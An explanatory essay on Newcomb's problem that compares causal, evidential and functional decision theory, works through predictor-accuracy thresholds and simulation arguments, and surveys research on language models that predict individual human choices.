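# Decision theories and AI that predicts human choices

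## The prediction problem and three theories of rational choice

Decision theory is the study of how to choose well when the results of a choice are uncertain. The usual method is to calculate the expected value of each act, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products, and then choose the act with the highest expected value. Most theorists accept this method but disagree about which probabilities to use. The disagreement matters most when someone has predicted the choice and has already acted on the prediction.

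A predictor is a person or machine that predicts what someone will choose. It may be a psychologist who has interviewed that person, or an AI system that has learned from records of other people's choices. Three theories conflict on what someone facing a predictor should choose: causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). The standard case for comparing the theories is a puzzle about two boxes of money, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb.

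### Newcomb's problem

A person stands in front of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box, which is called one-boxing, or take both, which is two-boxing. Some time ago a predictor with an excellent record forecast which it would be. If it expected one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box. If it expected two-boxing, it left that box empty. The person knows all of this except what the forecast was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the four possible outcomes:

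| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Person takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Person takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. But an accurate predictor makes two of the four cells rare. People who take one box mostly land in the top left cell, which pays a thousand times as much as the bottom right, where people who take both mostly land.

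*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) states the conditions the puzzle needs. The predictor cannot see the future. Nobody can alter the boxes once the predictor has filled them, and the person then has plenty of time to think. The person cares only about the money, and only about this one round. Without these conditions, one-boxing could make sense for ordinary reasons, such as building a reputation for the next round, and there would be no dispute. Neal also holds that the predictor can be far from perfect, and that present-day statistical methods could predict well enough.

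The predictor's accuracy, r, is the probability that its forecast matches the person's choice. Neal takes r to be the same for people who one-box and people who two-box. This assumption matters because, as Isaac Levi pointed out in 1975, high overall accuracy is not enough to set up the problem. Suppose nine people in ten one-box. A machine that always forecasts one-boxing will be right 90% of the time, but it fills the box for everybody, so a person's choice gives no clue to what is inside.

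### Evidence without causation

A choice made today can be evidence about what the predictor put in a box yesterday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, because the same bias affects both tosses, even though the first has no effect on the second.

A predictor works in a similar way. Yesterday it based its forecast on something about the person, perhaps their habits or way of reasoning, and today the same thing leads to their choice. Someone who takes only one box learns that the predictor probably forecast this, and so that the box is probably full. The probability that the box is full is r given one-boxing and 1 − r given two-boxing. But taking the second box does not cause the first to be empty.

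### Evidential decision theory

EDT goes back to Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and Arif Ahmed is a prominent defender today. Its rule is to choose the act with the highest expected value given that one performs it:

EDT value of a = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Here a is an act, o is a possible outcome, and Σ means that one adds up the products for all the outcomes. The term u(o) is how much the person values outcome o, which in this puzzle is just the number of dollars. P(o | a) is the person's probability for o on the condition that they do a. With r at 0.99:

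- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So a follower of EDT one-boxes, with two qualifications. First, the formula fails if the person is certain of what they will do, because a probability conditional on an act with zero probability is undefined. Second, Ellery Eells argued that EDT, properly applied, favours two-boxing, because people can notice their own inclinations before they act. Once they have noticed the inclination that the predictor relied on, their act gives no further evidence about the box. Most writers on both sides still treat EDT as a theory that recommends one-boxing.

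### Causal decision theory

David Lewis complained that the evidential rule amounts to "managing the news": it favours acts that would be good signs, including signs of things the person has no control over. CDT puts effects in the place of signs. Robert Stalnaker sketched the idea in a letter to Lewis in 1972. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed it, and Lewis and James Joyce later gave it other formulations. Gibbard and Harper's version is:

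CDT value of a = Σ P(a □→ o) × u(o)

The box-and-arrow stands for a counterfactual conditional, so P(a □→ o) is the probability that o would come about if the person were to do a. Lewis reached the same recommendations by another route:

CDT value of a = Σ P(k) × u(a, k)

Each k is a complete hypothesis about how the things the person cares about depend causally on what they do now, and u(a, k) is the worth of doing a if k is true. What matters is that P(k) stands alone, with no "given a" attached. In Newcomb's problem there are two such hypotheses, that the opaque box is full whatever the person does and that it is empty whatever the person does. If p is the person's probability for the first:

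- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of p. The predictor's accuracy does not appear in the calculation. It can affect p, the probability the person assigns to the box being full, but p is the same on both lines.

### Functional decision theory

FDT is much younger. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, start from the thought that a way of making decisions is like a mathematical function, and that the same function can be at work in more than one place. Two sound calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and neither one causes the other to do so. An accurate predictor has, in effect, a model of the person's decision procedure, and the model and the person will tend to give the same answer for the same reason.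 The FDT rule is to choose as if fixing the output of that procedure wherever someone runs or models it:

FDT value of a = Σ P(o | do(f(P, G, x) = a)) × u(o)

In the inner part, the function f is the person's decision procedure. Its inputs are P, the person's probabilities; G, a map of what depends on what; and x, whatever the person has observed. The operator "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting one variable to a chosen value, recalculating everything that depends on it according to the map, and leaving the rest unchanged.

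CDT can use the same operator, with do(a) in place of do(f(P, G, x) = a). A follower of CDT imagines making a different bodily movement, which would not affect the forecast. A follower of FDT imagines the decision procedure giving a different answer, which would affect both the movement and the forecast. At 99% accuracy, FDT therefore gives expected payoffs of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as EDT.

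FDT and EDT recommend different choices in other cases. In one, smoking does not cause cancer, but an arterial lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the person, and escaping a fatal cancer is worth $1,000,000. A follower of EDT refrains because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Followers of CDT and FDT smoke. The lesion is not a model of anyone's reasoning, so changing the output of the person's decision procedure would not change whether they have the lesion.

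In another case both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one only if it expects the person to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. Someone who sees the million learns nothing more about it from their own choice, so a follower of EDT takes both boxes, as does a follower of CDT. A follower of FDT still leaves the $1,000, because the predictor acted on its prediction of what the person's decision procedure would output on seeing two full boxes. If that output were "take both", the second box would usually have been empty.

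The weak point is the map G. There are established methods for discovering what causes what, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has an equivalent for the wider kind of dependence they need. Their rule also requires a person to consider what would follow if a mathematical function had an output that it does not have, and there is no agreed theory of how to do that. Few academics support the theory. According to *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a blogger called Bentham's Bulldog joked that one could count its academic adherents on a single finger. The essay's author, who has published in the field, also supports the theory but accepts that it may be under-defined.

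### How accurate the predictor must be

The prizes in Newcomb's problem are so lopsided that EDT favours one-boxing even against a mediocre predictor. Let S be the sure prize and L the large one. One-boxing has an evidential value of rL. Two-boxing has a value of (1 − r)(L + S) + rS, which simplifies to (1 − r)L + S. One-boxing is better when

rL > (1 − r)L + S

Moving the L terms to one side gives (2r − 1)L > S, and therefore

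r > (L + S) / (2L)

For $1,000 and $1,000,000 the threshold is 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) uses 90% accuracy as an illustration, which gives one-boxing an expected value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. The threshold can be higher when the stakes are smaller. With a sure prize of $1 and a large prize of $3 it is 4/6, or two thirds, so a follower of EDT would take both boxes if the predictor were right 60% of the time.

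If the predictor's accuracy differs between one-boxers and two-boxers, EDT recommends one-boxing when the probability that the box is full given one-boxing exceeds the probability that it is full given two-boxing by more than S/L. For the original prizes, S/L is a tenth of a percentage point. FDT has the same threshold as long as the whole correlation comes from the predictor's model of the person's reasoning. CDT has no threshold because it recommends two-boxing at any accuracy.

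### The dominance argument

The case for two-boxing does not have to go through expected values. It can run like this:

1. The opaque box already contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the person's choice has no influence on which.
2. If it contains $1,000,000, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000.
3. If it contains nothing, taking both boxes yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing.
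4. If one act does better than another in every state of the world that the person cannot affect, it is irrational to choose the other.
5. So it is irrational to take only one box.

Premise 4 is the principle of dominance, which fails without its restriction to what the person cannot affect. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, illustrate this with an extortionist in a car park who promises to smash a driver's windshield unless the driver pays $10. Whether the windshield ends up broken or whole, the driver would rather have kept the $10. But refusing to pay would be absurd, because paying keeps the windshield whole.

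When Nozick discussed the puzzle in Scientific American (1974), many of the readers who wrote in held that dominance applies only where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and whether the million is there is plainly not independent of the choice. This stricter condition would block the dominance argument for taking both boxes. Its drawback is that it would also block the argument for smoking in the lesion case, which most people find compelling.

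Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, illustrates the case for taking both boxes with a friend who has looked inside the opaque box. Whatever the friend saw, if they wish the chooser well, they will hope the chooser takes both.

Even so, some philosophers reject premise 4, including some two-boxers. Spencer and Wells imagine a predictor who likes to frustrate people. A person can take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes, A and B, which hold $100 between them. If the predictor expected the person to take A, all the money is in B, and vice versa. If it expected them to take the envelope, each box holds $50. The causal expected values of A and B always add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more, and taking the envelope is never rational according to CDT. But anyone who takes a box will probably find it empty. Spencer and Wells think it rational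 to take the envelope, and they use this case to build a counterexample to dominance. They still defend two-boxing, but on other grounds.

Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* argues against causal decision theory with a choice between two bets. Let P be the claim that the state of the world yesterday was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2 today. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 is better either way, and P is about the past, so by dominance Suzie should take Bet 1. But suppose she also believes that earlier states of the world determine everything she does. Then she knows that she will lose $1 if she takes Bet 1 and win $1 if she takes Bet 2. A causal theorist has to explain why she should knowingly take the losing bet. This case is harder to dismiss than Newcomb's problem because it doesn't require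 a mysterious predictor.

### "Why aren't you rich?"

The best-known argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. If many people of each kind face a predictor that is 99% accurate, the one-boxers will average $990,000 and the two-boxers $11,000. Proponents ask why two-boxers end up with so much less if their choice is the rational one.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replied on behalf of the two-boxers that they never had the chance to be rich, because the million was not there when they chose. The one-boxers mostly had $1,001,000 in front of them and left $1,000 of it behind. Gibbard and Harper had already argued that a good enough predictor can reward irrational behaviour, so irrational people may do well because of how the predictor acts, and their success doesn't show that their choice was rational.

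Lewis then asked whether one-boxers must accept this moral, and reluctantly decided that they need not. Suppose the predictor instead announces that it will leave a million for whichever choice EDT counts as irrational. Once people believe this, making that choice is strong evidence that they will get the million, so EDT counts it as rational, which contradicts the setup. A predictor therefore cannot openly reward choices that EDT considers irrational, though it can do so for CDT. Evidential theorists can go on treating foreseeable riches as a mark of rationality, and causal theorists can go on denying it. Lewis called this a standoff. Adam Bales, in *Richness and rationality*, also concludes that the argument does not settle whether CDT is adequate.

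When the person knows what is in the boxes, EDT favours taking both, yet people who would leave the $1,000 tend to end up richer. The one-boxer therefore has to explain why riches count when the contents are unknown but not when they are known. A one-boxer in the dialogue of *Riches and Rationality* replies that two people face the same choice only if they have the same evidence. On this view, someone who knows that the box is empty faces a different choice from someone who knows that it is full, so comparing their winnings proves nothing.

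Yudkowsky and Soares cannot use that reply, since they leave the $1,000 even when they can see the million. They instead dispute the charge that the predictor rewards irrationality. They argue that Newcomb's predictor pays for a predicted act, however the person arrives at it, so anyone can collect by being predictably willing to take one box. This differs from a predictor invented to enrich people for following a silly rule, such as always picking the act that comes first in the alphabet. Calling one-boxing irrational at this stage assumes the thing in dispute.

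That is a fair point about the charge, but it does not show that one-boxers do better in general. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a demon that predicts what a person would do in Newcomb's original problem and puts a million dollars in the box only if they would take both. Against this demon, committed one-boxers get $1,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. Which disposition earns more therefore depends on which predictors people encounter. A reader of Schwarz's post replied that people routinely give power and help to those they judge trustworthy, whereas such demons are rare. That seems right, but it is an empirical claim that cannot be settled by the formulas.

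### Commitment, precommitment and randomization

The two sides agree on more when the person learns about the boxes before the predictor makes its forecast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal theorist can then say that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, even though one-boxing itself is irrational. How much such a measure helps depends on when the person takes it and how much of it the predictor can observe.

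A commitment settles a later choice in advance, so that the person carries it out even when doing so no longer benefits them. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two ways to understand this. In the first, the person has an extra option that leads directly to the result of following the plan, much as if they had given a lawyer irrevocable orders to take one box for them. In the second, the person has unusual willpower and does what they planned. A commitment made after the prediction cannot put money in the box, so according to causal decision theory, binding oneself to one-box at that stage gives up $1,000, just as one-boxing does.

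A precommitment is a commitment made before the forecast. This changes the causal calculation because the commitment can still affect the forecast. Suppose that binding oneself to one-box raises the chance of a full box from q to q′. The bound person can expect q′L, while the unbound person, who will take both boxes, can expect qL + S. Precommitment therefore has the higher expected payoff if q′ − q is greater than S/L, which is a tenth of a percentage point for the original prizes. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that a person who can commit at this stage should do so. Followers of FDT don't need to precommit, because they already act as they would have wanted to bind themselves to act.

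The gain comes entirely from changing what the predictor expects. A private vow that leaves no trace in what the predictor examines does not change q, and a person who keeps it forgoes $1,000. A two-boxer would benefit from a vow that the predictor can see but the person can quietly drop, so an accurate predictor has to judge whether the person will keep the vow as well as whether they have made it.

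Randomization means letting a chance device determine the choice after the forecast is made. The predictor may have correctly forecast that the person will toss a coin, and may have the exact odds, but it cannot determine how the coin will land. If the toss comes first and the predictor has access to the result, randomizing no longer protects the person from being predicted, because they are then following an ordinary plan to act on a known result.

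Whether randomizing helps also depends on what the predictor does when it can know only the odds of each choice. If it knows those odds exactly and fills the opaque box whenever one-boxing is more likely, a person who one-boxes with a probability of 51% would always find the million there and would average $1,000,490, which is $490 more than someone who always one-boxes. Nozick ruled this out in a note to his paper by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the person to randomize.

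## Boxes filled from a personal profile or from a simulation

The right choice in Newcomb's problem may depend on how the predictor makes its forecast. Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, considers two methods. A predictor could collect some facts about each person and use statistics about similar people, which is possible today. Or it could simulate the person's thoughts in detail, which may never be possible. Neal defends CDT and argues that it recommends two-boxing against a predictor that uses statistics, but one-boxing against a predictor that runs a simulation.

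### Forecasts from a person's category

Groups of people differ in almost every habit, so they presumably also differ in how often they would take one box. A predictor can make use of this if it knows how people in each group tend to choose. In one of Neal's examples the population has two groups:

| | Share of the population | Members who one-box | Chance that the predictor forecasts one-boxing |
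|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 5% | 13.9% |
| Group B | 20% | 55% | 100% |

One-boxers make up 15% of this population, with 4% of the population being one-boxers in group A and 11% being one-boxers in group B. The obvious rule is to forecast one-boxing for everyone in group B and two-boxing for everyone in group A. That rule is right about 73.3% of the one-boxers (11 out of 15) and 89.4% of the two-boxers (76 out of 85). To make the two figures equal, the predictor also forecasts one-boxing for a randomly chosen 13.9% of group A. It is then right about 77.0% of one-boxers and 77.0% of two-boxers.

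The same method works with any number of categories. Let w be a category's share of the population, q the proportion of its members who one-box, and p the probability with which the predictor forecasts one-boxing for them. Then

accuracy for one-boxers = Σ wqp / Σ wq

accuracy for two-boxers = Σ w(1 − q)(1 − p) / Σ w(1 − q)

and the predictor looks for values of p that make the two equal.

Finding q is hard because people's answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do with real money at stake. Neal's predictor therefore has to deceive people. It runs fake trials in which it claims, say, 70% accuracy, bribes people to vouch for its record, and watches what the participants choose. If their choices would not allow 70% accuracy, it repeats the trials with lower figures until it can achieve the accuracy it claims.

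More facts about each person should improve the forecasts, but twenty yes-or-no facts produce more than a million categories. A statistical model that uses the facts only singly and in pairs needs only 231 numbers, and the predictor can then group people by their modelled probability of one-boxing. Neal thinks it practically certain that ordinary biographical information and crude brain measurements would raise a predictor's accuracy well above 50.05%, the threshold for the original prizes.

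### When people know their own category

If people know enough about a forecast of this kind, their choice can stop being evidence of what was forecast. Someone who knows the table above and knows they are in group A can work out that their opaque box has a 13.9% chance of being full, whatever they choose. Even by the evidential formula, one-boxing is then worth $139,000 and two-boxing $140,000. Two-boxing is therefore the better choice under both EDT and CDT, so this is no longer a Newcomb problem.

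In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) tell a story in which this happens, apparently without meaning to. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, interviews two contestants on a game show. A single parent takes one box and wins the million. A philosophy graduate student takes both and leaves with $1,000, while her classmates nod in approval. Cassandra had asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student. As Neal points out, the student knew what her classmates thought of one-boxing, so she could tell before choosing that the box was empty. Taking only that box would have left her with nothing.

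A member of the population in the table who has no idea which category they belong to should instead be 77% confident that the forecast is right, whichever choice they make. People almost always know their occupation, but they may well not know their brain volume or whether they carry a particular gene variant.

In a middle case, people know their category but not how its members tend to choose. Their own choice then gives them a little evidence about how the others choose, and so about the forecast. Neal calculates how accurate such a person should expect the predictor to be in their own case when it is right 70% of the time overall. If there are two groups of equal size, the figure is still 70%. If one group has 80% of the population, the figure is 71.7% for its members and 63.1% for members of the smaller group, provided that they start with no view about how either group behaves. Private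 knowledge can further weaken the evidence that a person's choice gives about the forecast. Someone who knows they have a characteristic that the predictor ignores and only a fifth of people share should put the accuracy at about 56%.

Neal thinks that a case with large departures from 70% is no longer a proper Newcomb problem. But EDT can still recommend one-boxing in such a case. In his least favourable example, a person in the smaller group has strong prior opinions about both groups, and should think the box is full with probability 0.769 if they one-box and 0.713 if they two-box. The gap is 5.6 percentage points, and with the original prizes EDT needs a gap of only 0.1 points to recommend one-boxing. So a person needs nearly complete self-knowledge before the two theories agree.

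### The case for taking both boxes

Neal argues for two-boxing by way of simpler cases, starting with the lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. Defenders of EDT can use Eells's argument to recommend smoking, because a person who has noticed a craving learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking. Neal blocks this reply with a version in which everyone has the same desire to smoke and knows the same facts, but the lesion makes people more likely to reason as CDT recommends. There is no longer a telltale craving to notice, so EDT appears to advise against smoking. He thinks smoking is still the right choice, because abstaining does not remove the lesion.

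Eells objected that a common cause could not affect which decision rule a rational person uses. Neal answers that decades of disagreement about Newcomb's problem show how easily careful people end up with different rules.

His next case is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It has found out how many people in some population would one-box. If they are a majority it fills everyone's opaque box, and otherwise it fills nobody's. Participants know only that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and at first they think these equally likely. A typical participant who takes one box should then believe that one-boxers are the majority with a probability of

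(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. Yet everybody in the population has the same amount in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the usual objection that two-boxers end up poorer doesn't apply.

An evidential theorist could reply by looking at many populations, half of them with a one-boxing majority. Across all of these, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. The causal theorist will say that taking one box doesn't move anyone to a luckier population. This is the old dispute about which comparison matters, and the impersonal case doesn't settle it. But the case does remove the feeling that the forecast is about oneself, and that feeling may explain much of the appeal of one-boxing.

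Neal then imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, reading, diet and ancestry, and a predictor that forecasts each resident's choice and is right about 80% of them. It might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Neal says that if the participants knew exactly how their choices came to be linked to the forecasts, they would see that they should take both boxes. Since that holds for every possible explanation of the link, they should also take both when they don't know which one is true.

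Ahmed rejects this last step, and Neal quotes his reply. People's choice is a sign of what is in the box only until they learn the explanation. They therefore face two different problems, before and after learning it, and it can be rational to one-box in the first and two-box in the second. Anyone who insists that the answer must be the same is assuming that only causal connections matter, which EDT denies.

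Neal tries to make this position look unattractive. Suppose that a gene explains both the choices and the forecasts, and that a participant can pay $500 to find out which variant they have. Whatever the result, they will then take both boxes, so it seems they might as well take both now and keep the $500. In the smoking case, he thinks a follower of EDT would pay for a similar test and then smoke regardless. But that seems to follow only if paying is itself a good sign. If paying is no sign of anything, and half the boxes are full, a follower of EDT would value paying for the gene test and taking both boxes at $500,500, and one-boxing without the test at $800,000, so they would prefer not to know. Many people will find this preference strange as well, but Ahmed's reply explains it, because the test would destroy the evidential link that makes one-boxing attractive.

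Viger and colleagues accept that there is a common cause and still favour taking one box. They compare a decision to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, so it cannot affect the shot, yet a golfer who plans to stop short will hit the ball badly. They argue that the interview and the later choice likewise come from one coherent set of beliefs and desires, and that the only reliable way to get the million is to be a person who follows through. This is good advice for someone who has yet to meet the predictor, but it is less convincing for someone already standing in front of the boxes. That person has plenty of time to reconsider, whereas a golfer has a fraction of a second and may be physically unable to separate the two halves of the swing.

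### A predictor that simulates the person

Statistics about groups will not make a predictor right 99.99% of the time, because some people change their minds repeatedly or decide because of a memory that happens to surface. Neal thinks that near-perfect accuracy would require the predictor to scan the person's brain and simulate both their thoughts and the room they are in. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and nobody knows whether an imperfect one would be close enough. An AI program taking part in the experiment would be much easier to copy.

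If such a simulation is possible, and is conscious, it changes the problem. The simulated person believes they are standing in front of two boxes, just as the real one does. So anyone in this position has to consider that they may be the simulation, whose choice determines whether the predictor puts the million in the box. Scott Aaronson and Neal both made this point in the 2000s, and Neal now works out the figures. He assumes that the person thinks it equally likely that they are real or simulated, and that in either case they care about what the real person receives. Taking one box rather than two then has these effects:

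- If they are the real person, the real person gets $1,000 less.
- If they are the simulation, the real person gets $1,000,000 more.

The causal gain from one-boxing is therefore

½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

If the predictor uses a simulation, two-boxing no longer dominates, because the choice may affect what is in the box. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing, which has the better expected effects. EDT also recommends it, so the case doesn't help decide between the two theories. Neal concludes more generally that if only a simulation can be nearly perfect, the strong intuition to take one box from a nearly perfect predictor doesn't count against CDT.

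The result does not depend on even odds. If s is the probability of being the simulation, one-boxing has the better expected effects when s × $1,000,000 is greater than (1 − s) × $1,000, which is true when s is above 1/1001, or about 0.1%. At even odds, one-boxing still has the better expected effects if the simulated person values a dollar for the real person more than a thousandth as much as the real person does. If they care nothing about the real person, however, CDT recommends two-boxing again, because the choice then matters to them only if they are real. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who has the real person's thoughts and memories and cannot tell which of the two they are.

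### Why several simulations can favour randomizing

A predictor that can't simulate a person perfectly might run several simulations and go with the majority. Neal considers a case with three. If all three would otherwise take one box, one of them could take both without changing the prediction, because the other two would still be a majority. The real person gains an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes, so it can make sense to take both with a small probability.

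Suppose that the real person and every simulation one-box with a probability of p, each using a separate random draw. At least two of the three simulations one-box with a probability of 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The real person's expected winnings are

$1,000,000 × [3p²(1 − p) + p³] + $1,000 × (1 − p)

This is highest when p(1 − p) = 1/6000, so p is about 0.99983. The person should take both boxes about one time in 6,000, and will average eight cents more than the $1,000,000 they would get by always one-boxing.

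The participant gets the same value of p if they do the calculation without knowing whether they are the real person or one of the three simulations. They have a one in four chance of being the real person, in which case one-boxing costs them $1,000. They have a three in four chance of being a simulation, in which case their choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). At the best value of p, the expected gain and loss from one-boxing are equal, so the person has no reason to regret either result of the draw.

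A gain of eight cents is trivial, but the gain is larger when the prizes are closer together. With $10,000 in place of the million, the best p is about 0.983 and the gain is about $8.43. The case also counts against a common argument for one-boxing, which treats the person and the simulations as a single decision-maker that must always make the same choice. Here they do better because they can occasionally choose differently. That would not work if the predictor could reproduce the random draw.

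### Does the simulation have to be conscious?

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. On this view, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is conscious. Others think it could behave exactly like the person but feel nothing. Someone who is certain that the simulation feels nothing and that they are conscious can conclude that they are not the simulation. Neal thinks they should then treat the forecast like one based on categories and take both boxes.

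But few people can be that certain. Suppose someone assigns probability c to the simulation being conscious and, if it is, thinks they are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. Their probability of being the simulation is then c/2, and CDT favours one-boxing if c is above about 0.2%. So even someone who strongly doubts functionalism can have a causal reason to leave the $1,000.

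Using consciousness to rule out being the simulation has another difficulty. An unconscious simulation would still go through the steps of the argument, including the conclusion that it is conscious and therefore real. It would then output "take both", and the predictor would leave the box empty. This does not change CDT's recommendation, because the real person's choice does not affect the simulation. FDT's recommendation depends only on whether the simulation runs the same decision procedure as the person, not on whether the person might be the simulation.

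### What FDT makes of nationality and occupation

FDT's advice therefore changes to taking both boxes when the forecast rests only on a trait such as nationality. Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between smoking and cancer in the lesion case "merely statistical", and the link between the person's choice and this forecast is similar. If the person's decision procedure had a different output, their nationality would be the same, and so would the forecast.

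In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) counts this against the theory. He argues that Yudkowsky and Soares present one-boxing as one of its main attractions, yet the theory doesn't recommend it in most versions of Newcomb's problem. A defender can accept this, because one-boxing makes sense only if the choice is connected to the prediction. If the predictor looks only at passports, taking both boxes doesn't change the forecast. This answer seems reasonable, but it means that followers of FDT have to know how the predictor works as well as how accurate it has been.

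MacAskill also complains that a tiny change in the predictor can reverse FDT's advice. This worry seems weaker. Suppose that the predictor models the person's reasoning with a probability of m, and otherwise goes by a trait. If the model's accuracy is r, the sure prize is S and the large prize is L, FDT favours one-boxing when

m(2r − 1)L > S

With the original prizes and a model that is right 70% of the time, m has to be above 0.25%. The expected values change smoothly as m rises, and the advice changes where they cross. CDT's advice also changes once a choice is likely enough to have a causal effect.

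Occupation is harder to classify than nationality. Suppose all a predictor knows about someone is that they work at an institute where everyone follows FDT, but it has watched many of their colleagues choose. It has no model of this person, but its statistics record what the same decision procedure did on other occasions, so the forecast seems to depend on that procedure. Whether it does depends on how similar two people's reasoning has to be to count as the same.

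### What counts as the same decision procedure

MacAskill objects that there is often no fact about which function a physical thing implements. A device that has only shown correct sums might be adding, or it might be computing a function that matches addition for every number anyone has tried but differs for larger ones. If there is no fact about which function a calculator implements, there is unlikely to be one for a brain, and then it is unclear what FDT recommends.

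In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz raises a related problem about supposing that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement, so if FDT in fact outputs "take one box", supposing that it outputs "take both" would imply that the box is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square. There are also no good models of what else would change under such a supposition, such as whether FDT's outputs for other problems would stay the same. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, notes that Levinstein and Soares, who defended FDT in a later paper, also admit that they lack a satisfactory account of such suppositions.

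Schwarz illustrates how far the supposition can reach with a person who is deciding whether to have children. Having children would make the person miserable, but they believe their father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably not exist, and they would much rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having children, although nothing the person does now can affect whether they were born.

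The calculator objection on its own has a fair answer. People can easily recognise that two calculators do the same job even if their displays use different symbols, because a simple translation connects them. An imperfect predictor is more of a problem, because a model that matches a person three times out of four is, strictly speaking, computing a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that errors weaken the dependence without removing it, but they give no general way to measure how much is left.

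The best reply may be one that Schwarz himself suggests. He asks why the follower of FDT doesn't simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". Such agents could exist, so this supposition requires no impossible mathematics. It also makes the question about the predictor easier to test, because we can ask whether the forecast would have been different if the person had been disposed to choose differently. It would not have been if the predictor looked only at their nationality, but it may well have been if the predictor interviewed them about how they make decisions.

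This version of FDT gives usable advice about most predictors, but it leaves out some cases the theory was meant to handle. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares want two people who reason identically, in separate rooms, to cooperate. But if one had a different disposition, that would not obviously change what the other does.

### How accurately AI forecasts individuals

Binz, Akata and colleagues built Centaur, a system to predict choices in psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They took Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur then forecast each choice from the description of the experiment and what the participant had done so far.

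The researchers scored Centaur by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people actually do. Centaur scored 0.44, against 0.56 for specialised psychological models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These scores mean that the models typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, 57% and 56%, respectively. These percentages are not the share of choices predicted correctly, because a model can rank the right option first without giving it a high probability.

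Centaur also did better than untrained Llama on experiments that were not in its training data. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) followed up with fourteen models of between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. Size did not limit how well they predicted choices in familiar kinds of experiment, but larger models transferred better to new ones. That matters for Newcomb's problem because few people have faced it for real money, so a predictor would have little data to learn from.

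Other researchers build "digital twins", language models that are given a long record of one person's answers and are meant to answer new questions as that person would. An early large-scale example is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), which used two-hour interviews with 1,052 American adults. They originally found that the simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

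A revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, and reports the accuracy figures behind such ratios. Given the interview and other survey answers, the model picked the right answer 72.8% of the time. People repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. But always guessing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and adding age, sex, politics and other demographic details raised this only to 60.4%. An open model that the researchers trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%.

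The results were much worse for choices with money at stake. Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games, including a prisoner's dilemma. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, while guessing the group's average for everybody was off by 0.28. People were fairly consistent, with choices that differed from their own earlier ones by only 0.21, so the model missed something predictable about them. The researchers attribute this partly to the model's tendency to overpredict how much people maximise their earnings.

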